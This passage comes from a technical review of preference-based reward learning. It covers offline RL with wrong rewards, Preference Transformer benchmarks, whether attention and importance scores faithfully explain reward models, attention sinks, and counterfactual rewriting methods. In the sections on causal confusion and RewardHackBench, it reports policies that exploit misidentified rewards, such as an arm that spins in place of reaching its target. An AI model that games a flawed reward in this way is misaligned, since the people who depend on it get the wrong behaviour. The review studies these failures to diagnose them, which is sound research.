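Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provided much broader evidence in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets the policies still did well, and a few beat those trained on the true reward.

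Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about situations missing from the recordings, and that the recordings are often biased in a helpful way. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing that happens after a fall. A pessimistic algorithm avoids those missing situations and learns to keep hopping, even if the reward penalises hopping. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given while staying within the data, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is a good one.

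The reward matters more when a policy can stay within the data and still perform either well or badly. HalfCheetah recordings always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and training with wrong rewards on them mostly did no better than copying the recordings. A better reward was also needed for the hopper and walker "medium-replay" datasets, which mix many stages of training.

These findings weaken some, but not all, of the evidence for Preference Transformer. On one walker dataset used by Kim and colleagues, policies trained with the true reward and with each of the three learned rewards scored between 107.8 and 110.4, so results on that dataset don't distinguish the methods. However, their largest gap in locomotion came from a medium-replay dataset, and neither of the 2023 studies tested AntMaze, where the reward clearly mattered. In one maze, the policy scored 0 with the LSTM's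 reward and 44 with the true reward.

### New datasets with a known floor

Some later studies, including *Uni-RLHF*, kept using D4RL, while others moved to the robot-arm tasks of MetaWorld. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often worked in MetaWorld too, but they had changed the tasks so that a recording ended when the robot succeeded. This change creates a helpful bias. In the original tasks, successes and failures both last 500 steps.

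Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new MetaWorld datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and checked each one by training policies on wrong rewards. On the eight main tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 56% to 100% of attempts, while those trained on zero rewards succeeded in 0.2% to 26%. Gao and colleagues chose these datasets because of the problem with D4RL.

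The check also gives a baseline for judging other results. In the task of sweeping an object into a target ("sweep into" in the table below), a zero reward scores 24.7%. With 200 labels, Gao and colleagues' plain Markovian model scored 24.8%, so its learned reward seems to have been no more useful than a zero reward.

### Preference Transformer on other benchmarks

Preference Transformer led the Markovian model by 29 points on AntMaze, but its results on MetaWorld are much less consistent. The table gives success rates in per cent on the six tasks that both MetaWorld studies used. Gao and colleagues reported the results with 100 labels, and Choi and colleagues reported the rest.

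| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Markovian, 100 labels | Preference Transformer, 100 labels | Markovian, 500 labels | Preference Transformer, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 43.1 |
| Sweep into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 45.6 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 98.0 | 75.6 | 50.5 | 82.4 |
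| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 92.4 | 72.4 | 98.1 | 88.7 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.3 |

With 100 labels, Preference Transformer failed at sweeping in all five runs, while the Markovian model succeeded in 40% of attempts. On "sweep into", Preference Transformer led by 13 percentage points. The results varied a lot between runs, so that lead could be chance, but it grew with 200 labels, when Preference Transformer succeeded in 54% of attempts and the Markovian model in 25%.

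On three of the six tasks, the better model differs between the two studies, although both used the same recordings, labels based on the true reward, and the same policy-learning algorithm (implicit Q-learning, or IQL). Differences in how the researchers built and trained the models probably matter more than the number of labels. The policy trained with the Markovian model pulled the lever in 98% of attempts with 100 labels in one study, but in only 51% with 500 labels in the other.

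It is also hard to say why Preference Transformer does so much better on AntMaze than on MetaWorld:

- Kim and colleagues used human labels, and the MetaWorld labels in the table came from a scripted teacher. But Preference Transformer also led on AntMaze with scripted labels.
- It led on the medium-sized mazes with only 100 labels, and trailed on sweeping with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000.
- Gao and colleagues suggest that its greater complexity hurts it on some tasks. Choi and colleagues ran it at the same size as in the original experiments, though, so size can matter only in combination with the task.
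- The tasks themselves differ. Kim and colleagues' segments had 100 steps and Choi and colleagues' had 25, which leaves less history for a transformer to use. AntMaze also gives a reward only near the goal, while MetaWorld gives a graded reward at every step.

*Uni-RLHF* provides an independent check on the AntMaze results. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics compared the clips, and the researchers trained a Markovian model and a transformer similar to Kim and colleagues'. On the same four AntMaze datasets, again with IQL, the Markovian model averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1. The transformer's 29-point lead in the original study disappeared, mainly because the Markovian model scored far above its original 20.2. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset, where Kim and colleagues' transformer had led by 73 points, the *Uni-RLHF* transformer scored 22.7 and the Markovian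 model 87.1.

The comparison also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. Over all six AntMaze datasets in *Uni-RLHF*, the transformer led by 0.2 points with IQL and by 13 with another algorithm, CQL. With a third, TD3BC, both models scored close to 0 on the four larger mazes. The paper attributes the transformer's advantages to its ability to capture key events, but a difference in credit assignment alone should not vanish when the policy-learning algorithm changes. (Each score is an average of only three runs, so some of these differences may be noise.)

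Gao and colleagues also tried 200 human labels on two tasks. Policies trained with Preference Transformer closed the box in 19% of attempts and swept the object into the target in 39%, compared with 1% and 54% with scripted labels. They did not report results for a Markovian model trained on the human labels, so the test doesn't show whether Preference Transformer's weights helped.

### Other explanations for a better score

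Choi and colleagues' experiments show how much a score can improve when the method doesn't try to find the important steps. The table gives average success rates across their eight tasks with 500 labels.

| Reward model | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain Markovian model | 40 |
| Preference Transformer | 41 |
| Plain model, trained on a ranked list of segments | 46 |
| Plain model, with a different preference formula | 54 |
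| Plain model, trained for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 | 57 |
| Plain model, with both the ranked list and the different formula | 75 |

The different formula sets the probability of preferring clip A to R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), without the exponentials, and keeps every reward positive. Like the standard formula, it pushes all the rewards in a clip equally hard, so it is no better at separating the turn from the fall. Choi and colleagues suggest that the formula helps by widening the gaps between good segments and very good ones.

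Building the ranked list required comparing each new segment with several earlier ones to find its place, so the 500 labels covered only about 240 segments instead of 1,000. This gives the model more precise information about each segment's total, but fewer segments from which to work out the value of single steps. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing the totals better.

The effect of longer training shows that poor tuning can be mistaken for poor credit assignment. After 300 passes the plain model was still far from its best, so a model that simply learned faster would have looked better at assigning credit. Careful tuning also helped to remove most of Preference Transformer's lead on the D4RL hopper in *Inverse Preference Learning*. Capacity could also matter, since Kim and colleagues' transformer has several times as many adjustable weights as the two-layer network they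 compared it with. They mention that more layers and more training can improve the transformer further.

A learned reward can also help by being denser than the true one. In the hardest AntMaze dataset, a plain model trained on scripted labels for *Uni-RLHF* scored 49, while the true reward scored 30. The true reward is zero until the robot is close to the goal, so even a rough measure of progress gives the policy more to learn from. In one of Choi and colleagues' button-pressing tasks, their full method also beat the true reward, by 79% to 56%. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the step rewards are closer to the true ones.

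### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several fairly simple experiments could show whether a gain comes from better credit. Different studies have run different ones:

| Control | What it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, constant, random or negated rewards | Whether the recordings would produce a good policy anyway | Shin and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Choi and colleagues |
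| Equal weights | Whether uneven weights help at all | Gao and colleagues, Verma and Metcalf |
| Shuffled or random weights | Whether it matters which steps get the weight | Missing from Kim and colleagues' and Verma and Metcalf's tests |
| Comparison with known step rewards | Whether the step rewards are accurate | Gao and colleagues, Early and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| Different labels for the same recordings | Whether the policy follows the labels | Shin and colleagues |

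Li and colleagues recommend that every offline study report results with wrong rewards. They also propose measuring how much the data help by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score with a wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst score with a wrong reward is 80, the measure is 5. If the worst score is 0, the measure is 1.

Giving every step equal weight tests how well the network and its training work without the weighting. When Gao and colleagues ran this control, success rates fell clearly. But their weights come from an expert's recording, so the gain could also come from the extra information. To check this, they gave the same recording to three other methods. One used it to train the policy first, one to train the reward model first, and one to create extra comparisons. With 100 labels, these methods averaged between 30% and 47%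 success over the eight tasks, compared with 62% for their method. How a method uses the recording evidently matters, but this doesn't show that the weights fall on the right steps.

Shuffling would test that more directly. Before training, the researcher keeps the same set of weights for each segment but assigns them to its steps at random. Suppose equal weights give a success rate of 45% and the method's own weights give 62%. If shuffled weights give about 60%, uneven weighting helps for some reason unrelated to which steps matter. If they give 45% or less, the choice of steps probably explains the gain. (In text, most of the gain from splitting a score by attention sometimes remained with an even split.)

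Preference Transformer learns its importance weights during training, so the equivalent test would be to retrain it with fixed importance weights, either equal or random. The model would keep its memory of earlier steps and lose only the learned importance weights. The AntMaze results lack this comparison. *PrefMMT* succeeds without importance weights, which suggests that they may not be necessary, but the rest of its network is different too.

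Comparisons with known rewards have to be made at single steps to test credit assignment. Choi and colleagues plotted total learned reward against total true reward for 25-step segments and found that their method improved the match, but a model that divided every total evenly among the steps would do just as well on this test. Comparisons of single steps can also mislead, because potential shaping can make a useful reward look wrong.

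A policy's success in new situations is weak evidence that its reward model works on new trajectories. Li and colleagues tested their MetaWorld policies on 50 goals that did not appear in the recordings. Even with wrong rewards, two of the five algorithms generally matched or beat a policy that copied the data. A better test would freeze the reward model and use it to rank recordings from unfamiliar policies, or to train a new policy from different data.

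Another option is to train on the same recordings with opposite labels. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random attempts at controlling a cart with a pole attached, each lasting 200 steps. From these they trained one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another anticlockwise. The clockwise policy spun it in the intended direction for 128 steps on average and the anticlockwise policy for 190, compared with about 72 steps in each direction in the recordings. The recordings alone could not have produced both behaviours. These reward models used the plain sum, so learned weights were not necessary. But the direction of spin is visible at almost every step, which makes credit assignment easy here. A harder test would use a task where the decisive action comes well before its visible effect.

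## Do importance scores show what the reward model relies on?

A policy's success is only indirect evidence about credit. A more direct test is to change one step of a trajectory, keep the rest the same, and measure how much the reward model's output changes. Importance scores are faithful if changing a high-scoring step changes the output a lot and changing a low-scoring step hardly changes it. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model is right, so if a reward model relies on the colour of the floor, a faithful explanation has to include the floor.

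### One treasure, three answers

A short version of the Key task shows how much importance scores depend on the question being asked. A program picks up a key at step 1, does nothing at step 2, and reaches a treasure at step 3. The treasure is worth 1 point, but only if the program has the key. Suppose a reward model with memory has learned this rule perfectly.

| Method | Step 1 (key) | Step 2 (nothing) | Step 3 (treasure) | Sum |
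|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in score when the step is deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three rows are correct. The step rewards show when the model gives the point, which is what a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. Deletion shows what the recording would have scored without a step. Removing either the key or the treasure lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, more than the recording's total score. Shapley values divide the point fairly by averaging over the orders in which the steps could be added. The key adds 1 if it is added after the treasure and 0 if it is added before, so its average is one half, although no single edit to this recording changes the score by that amount.

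Even with importance weights, a step's share of the score can differ from how much the score changes when that step is deleted. Suppose the model gives the steps weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1.25. The weighted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, which add up exactly to the score. But the third reward depends on the key, so deleting step 1 changes that reward from 1.25 to 0 and lowers the score by 1, although step 1's share of the sum was 0. The exact sum describes how the model calculated this score, but it doesn't predict the score of a different recording.

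The shares in such a sum are also partly arbitrary. In the earlier example of Preference Transformer's calculation, the turn, the fall and the time on the floor had weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, −2 and −0.5, so the fall contributed −1.2. Adding 2 to every reward the model gives would raise every clip's score by 2, because the weights add up to 1. Every predicted preference would stay the same, but the fall would now contribute 0 and the turn 0.4. Comparing scores before and after an edit avoids this problem because the added constant cancels.

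### Why a large attention weight can mean little

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a list of numbers, or vector, and adds up the results. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 adds less to the output than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages had very large weights, but their contributions (weight times vector length) were generally small. For the marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the marker's weight hardly affected BERT's predictions.

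Multiplying each weight by the vector's length corrects the importance scores within one layer, but a score can still be assigned to the wrong step. After a few layers, the vector at step 40 also holds information from earlier steps, so a high weight there may reflect the turn at step 20. Preference Transformer combines information across steps by design, since it computes the reward at each step from a summary of the segment so far.

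A transformer also has many layers, each with several heads. Attention Based Credit uses one layer and averages its heads, while Hindsight PRIOR averages over layers. *Surgery* (2026) shows that in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first head of layer 32 concentrates its attention heavily on a single token, while the first head of layer 1 does not. Averaging the two obscures this difference and counts both heads equally, whatever their effect on the output. Using only the last layer leaves out the mixing of information in earlier layers.

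### The debate of 2019

Researchers had long used attention weights to explain text classifiers, usually by colouring the words with the highest weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. Most of their networks read a text with a bidirectional LSTM and combined its outputs with one attention layer.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in output when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were around 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement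 arises because the LSTM mixes information between positions.

They then kept each trained network fixed and swapped in different attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" led to the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a network that recognised diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were decisive.

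Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights ranked the attention layer's own inputs correctly. In one test, they removed the input with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen input. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the category, possibly because the documents contained the same evidence several times.

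Next they removed inputs one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the category changed. Removing inputs in order of their gradients often changed the category after fewer removals. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result.

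In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace swapped in new attention weights separately for every text, which breaks the link between a network and the weights it learned. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so other weights that give the same output almost certainly exist. They argued that a fair test has to train a whole network that makes the same predictions with different attention.

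Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train such networks. On film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights. The distance between the two sets of weights was 0.41, where the maximum is about 0.69. But the new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found with an automated search for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news tasks this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was little for attention to explain on those tasks.

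Their most interesting test gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows the network's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

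The original weights were the most useful, so they evidently hold information about which words matter for the task. That does not make them faithful, because the words that help a second network need not be the ones the first network relied on. The evidence for Attention Based Credit has the same limit. The reward model's attention helped to train a policy, so the weights were useful, but this does not show what the reward model's score depended on.

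The two papers disagree less than their titles imply. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, and concede that their own results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion aren't a gold standard either.

Both papers studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Preference Transformer is more like these networks than a chat model is, because it also mixes the steps before applying one layer of weights to produce a single number. The doubts therefore apply fairly directly to the spikes in its plotted weights.

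The debate led to several attempts to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparser attention, training with extra guidance, and Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for vector length. It also notes that Bastings and Filippova question why attention needs to be faithful when other measures of importance already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews later work, some of which holds that whether attention is faithful depends heavily on the task.

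### Attention sinks

Since then, research on large language models has found that much of their attention goes to tokens with almost no content, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also be sinks. The full stop that received much of the credit in one film review may have been one.

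The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a small vector is a harmless place for it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why this is often the first token. In a causal transformer, every position can attend to the first token, but the first token receives nothing from the others. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also finds small vectors in language models that generate text by diffusion, where the sink moves around but is always the token with the shortest vector.

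Sinks are hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which developers gave a large model an artificial sink to absorb the spare attention. The artificial sink worked in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the artificial sink out of the final design.

Sinks shouldn't be ignored altogether, however. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many heads that attend mainly to the sink seem to be redundant, yet deleting the first token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes information about the whole input. So a high weight on the first token may reflect spare attention, a structural role in the network or a summary of the content, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

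Attention weights can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model sometimes obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and sometimes didn't. Where the pull toward the word was strongest, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way.

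In a trajectory clip, the first step may get a high importance score just because of its position. An easy check is to start the clip ten steps later and recompute the scores. If the peak moves to the new first step, the original peak had little to do with what happened at the original first step.

One response is to train the network so that attention has more effect on its predictions. Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that recognises emotions in faces in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*. During training, they replace the attention weights with random ones, measure how the prediction changes, and train the network so that the difference between the two predictions favours the right answer. The prediction then depends on the pattern of attention as a whole, but a weight of 0.3 on the mouth still doesn't guarantee that changing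 the mouth would have three times the effect of changing a region with a weight of 0.1.

### The trouble with gradients and deletion

Gradients take little compute, but they describe only the effect of tiny changes, and a large change can have a very different effect. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a robot that leans less than 40 degrees, −2 to one that leans more than 60, and an intermediate score for angles between 40 and 60. For a robot lying flat on the floor, the gradient with respect to its angle is zero because leaning slightly less would not change the score, even though standing upright would raise it by 2.

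Deletion measures the effect of large changes, but it misses evidence that appears more than once. Suppose the program in the treasure example picks up two keys and needs only one. Deleting either key changes nothing, so both seem unimportant, but deleting both loses the point. Shapley values handle this better, giving each key one sixth of the credit and the treasure two thirds. The clip with the fall has the same problem. If the fall at step 40 is deleted but the robot still lies on the floor for the next 20 steps, the score may barely change. To find out whether the model relies on signs of a fall, a researcher would have to change all of those steps together.

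An edited sequence may also be unlike anything in the training data. With step 40 cut out, the robot jumps from one pose to another, which no real robot could do. If the score drops, either the missing step or the strange jump might have caused it. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights partly to limit this problem, since otherwise the combined vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Filling the gap with zeros isn't neutral either, because joint angles of zero are themselves a pose.

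Rerunning the episode from step 20 with a gentler turn would give a physically possible recording, but the robot might then stay on its feet for the rest of the clip. The score would then rise even if the reward model penalises only falls. Rerunning the episode therefore measures the total effect of the turn, including its effects on later steps. Changing the turn and leaving the later steps alone shows whether the model responds to the turn itself, but it produces a recording in which the robot falls for no visible reason.

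Between these extremes, one could replace a step with a similar one from another recording, chosen to fit its neighbours. A reasonable test of Preference Transformer's weights would be to do this for steps with high and low importance and compare how much the score changes. The test would need many segments, because a replacement can be unusual in ways that are hard to notice.

### Rewriting twice

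With text, a language model can make the edits and keep the result readable. These edits usually change a property of the whole answer, such as its length or tone, rather than a single token. Reward models can respond strongly to such properties.

The simplest way to measure a property's effect is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it. But if angry answers also contain more typos, this comparison mixes the effects of anger and typos. Using a language model to rewrite each answer so that only the property changes should help, but language models also make changes they weren't asked to make.

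Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for these extra changes by rewriting every answer twice. Take an answer y that has the property. The first rewrite, y′, removes it, and the second, y″, puts it back. The estimated effect is the average of

R(y″) − R(y′),

where R is the reward model's score. The original answer drops out. Both remaining texts have been through the language model, so habits such as correcting typos affect both and cancel. Answers that start without the property go through the same two rewrites in the opposite order.

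To test the method on a property with a known effect, the researchers chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening from "It was great" to "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Changing the opening back left the score at −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite gives the correct effect, 0. Over the whole dataset, the errors of the simple comparison and the single rewrite grew as the researchers added typos, while the double rewrite's error stayed near zero.

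For widely used reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the corrected estimates from the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. One model, built to reduce this bias in an earlier one, also seemed to have improved less than the simple comparison implied.

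The method assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption could easily fail for length, since a model that lengthens an answer may add useful facts that it wouldn't remove when shortening it. Some properties also don't suit every text. When GPT-4o made a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then more negative, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". The result is also an average over many answers, so it doesn't explain the score of any single answer.

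### Adding and removing a behaviour

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to explain single comparisons. Given two answers to the same prompt, the system writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". To test each description, a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the behaviour does help explain the difference, the first edit should raise that answer's score and the second should lower the other's.

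The results also serve as training data for the explainer, a smaller language model. The explainer first learns from descriptions written by GPT-4o, then generates many candidates for each pair of answers. Further training with DPO makes descriptions that passed both tests more likely than those that didn't. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed both tests with Qwen3-4B as the explainer, on 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models.

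| Source of the descriptions | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainer before DPO | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Explainer after DPO | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, but more than half of the descriptions still failed after training. About two thirds of GPT-4o's descriptions failed, although they presumably sounded reasonable. The tests count only the direction of each change, so if every edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the descriptions would pass both tests. A pass is therefore fairly weak evidence for any one description.

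He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so their results may have the bias that Reber and colleagues found. A rewrite that also tidies up the text would make the adding test easier to pass and the removing test harder, so requiring both gives some protection. The trained explainer's descriptions did pass the adding test more often than the removing test for all three reward models (65% against 59% for FsfairX). Two AI judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, but one of the judges was the model that had written the edits.

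One of the paper's examples shows that a high rating can miss a change in accuracy. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the behaviour under test is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The original answer suggested that cattle might have wings, so the edit made it more accurate as well as more direct. The edit meant to remove directness from the better answer moved the same fact to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This second edit isolates directness much better, and its effect was about half as large.

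As a stronger test, he and colleagues used the descriptions to change the reward models. They picked out behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding and overly polished language, and added them to answers that people had rejected. They then trained each reward model to keep scoring these answers below the preferred ones. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%, respectively. For the first two models, the descriptions seem to have identified something the scores depended on, but for Skywork, the targeted data raised accuracy by only 0.4 points more than ordinary data did.

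## Do importance scores show what moved the person?

An importance score can describe the reward model accurately and still be wrong about the rater. The model learned from the rater's choices, but different reasons can produce the same choices, so it may have learned a reason the rater never had.

### When the good clips are also slow

Suppose a rater dislikes falls and has no opinion about speed. Half the recordings come from a policy that walks slowly and stays upright, and half from one that runs and then falls. The rater picks the slow walk 88% of the time. A reward model can fit these choices with a penalty of either 2 points for falling or 1 point for every metre per second of average speed.

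| Behaviour | Average speed | In the recordings? | Score with a penalty for falling | Score with a penalty for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks slowly and stays up | 1 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Runs and falls | 3 | Yes | −2 | −3 |
| Runs and stays up | 3 | No | 0 | −3 |
| Lies down and keeps still | 0 | No | −2 | 0 |

Both models predict the recorded choices equally well. But a policy trained on the speed model will learn to lie down and keep still, because no other behavior scores higher. The rater would probably like that behavior least.

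The speed model's importance scores would peak at the fastest strides, and slowing those strides would raise the reward the model assigns, as expected if the scores explain the model faithfully. But anyone who took the scores as an explanation of the rater's choices would wrongly conclude that the rater objects to speed.

Labelling a few clips of a robot that runs without falling would help, but labelling more clips from the same two policies would not. Similarly, the rewards of steps x and y became clear only once x appeared without y.

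*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) compares preference learning to medical research, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Preference data are usually observational, because nobody assigned the features of the answers at random. The paper's conditions for inferring causes from such data include two that often fail in practice. Every combination of the relevant features must occur, and no hidden factor may affect both what raters see and what they choose.

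The test of the first condition used answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The labels came from a formula that gave following instructions three times the weight of truthfulness. As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs hardly changed (69.3% to 67.6%), but accuracy on answers where the two qualities tended to move in opposite directions fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic.

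The second condition fails when raters influence what they judge. People who test a chatbot for harmlessness write different prompts from people who want help. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar always matched each simulated user's aim to the type of prompt, all three of their reward models did well on familiar combinations but scored below 55% on mismatched ones.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

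Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage such mistakes can do. They trained ordinary summed-reward models on three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A scripted teacher supplied the labels, so the researchers knew the reason for each one. Each model learned from 52,326 comparisons, the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form.

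| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model scored the failing policy higher than the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failure. The Reacher arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and by spinning, the policy could push the speed far beyond anything in those data.

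The feeding robot failed differently. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The robot then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The spoon's position did matter to the teacher, so a list of important features would not have revealed the error.

These results are compatible with the offline experiments, in which wrong rewards did little harm. The offline algorithms stayed close to their recordings, while these policies trained in a simulator for a million steps and could adopt whatever behaviour the reward favoured.

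Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, performance fell almost in a straight line as they gave the reward model more features that had no bearing on the true reward. Removing such features did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant one.
- **Noisy labels.** They simulated raters who choose randomly according to the standard formula, give early steps less weight, skip pairs of bad trajectories, or make a mistake one time in ten. Accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.
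- **Missing information.** When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so it was the reward model that needed this information.
- **Complicated reasons.** A proper scratch depends on contact, force and movement together. More data, a larger network and cleaner inputs did not solve the task, but adding a single feature that recorded a successful scratch improved performance dramatically.

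Tien and colleagues used gradients to find out what the models relied on. For Reacher, the gradients helped show that the model rewarded joint speed, which explained the spinning. But the teacher's rule contained only the distance to the target and a penalty for effort. The importance scores were therefore useful for diagnosing the reward model, but would have been wrong as an account of what the teacher valued.

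### Reward models trained with interventions

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to break accidental links between features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing the training data. A language model lists the qualities an answer to a given question should have, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model trains on pairs made from these rewrites along with the original pairs. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labeled as ties, which teaches it to ignore differences that have nothing to do with the question.

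With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. An earlier method with a similar aim reached 82.5%. The new model also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

However, the labels on the edited pairs come from the editing instructions rather than from a rater's choice. If some raters do pick answers for their length or confident tone, training on these pairs moves the reward model further from what moved those raters. That may well produce a better policy, but training this way is a decision about which reasons should count.

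Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a stated reason to each comparison. In one test, a robot has to pick up or push the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red in the picking task and always blue in the pushing task. The reason given with every comparison is that the cube is larger. The researchers then swap the colours.

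Their method represents both the clip and the reason as lists of numbers and splits the clip's reward into two parts. One part, r∥, lies along the direction of the reason, and r⊥ is everything else. The stricter version of the method fits the labels with r∥ alone and adds the loss

(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²,

which discourages the model from using anything else to explain the choice.

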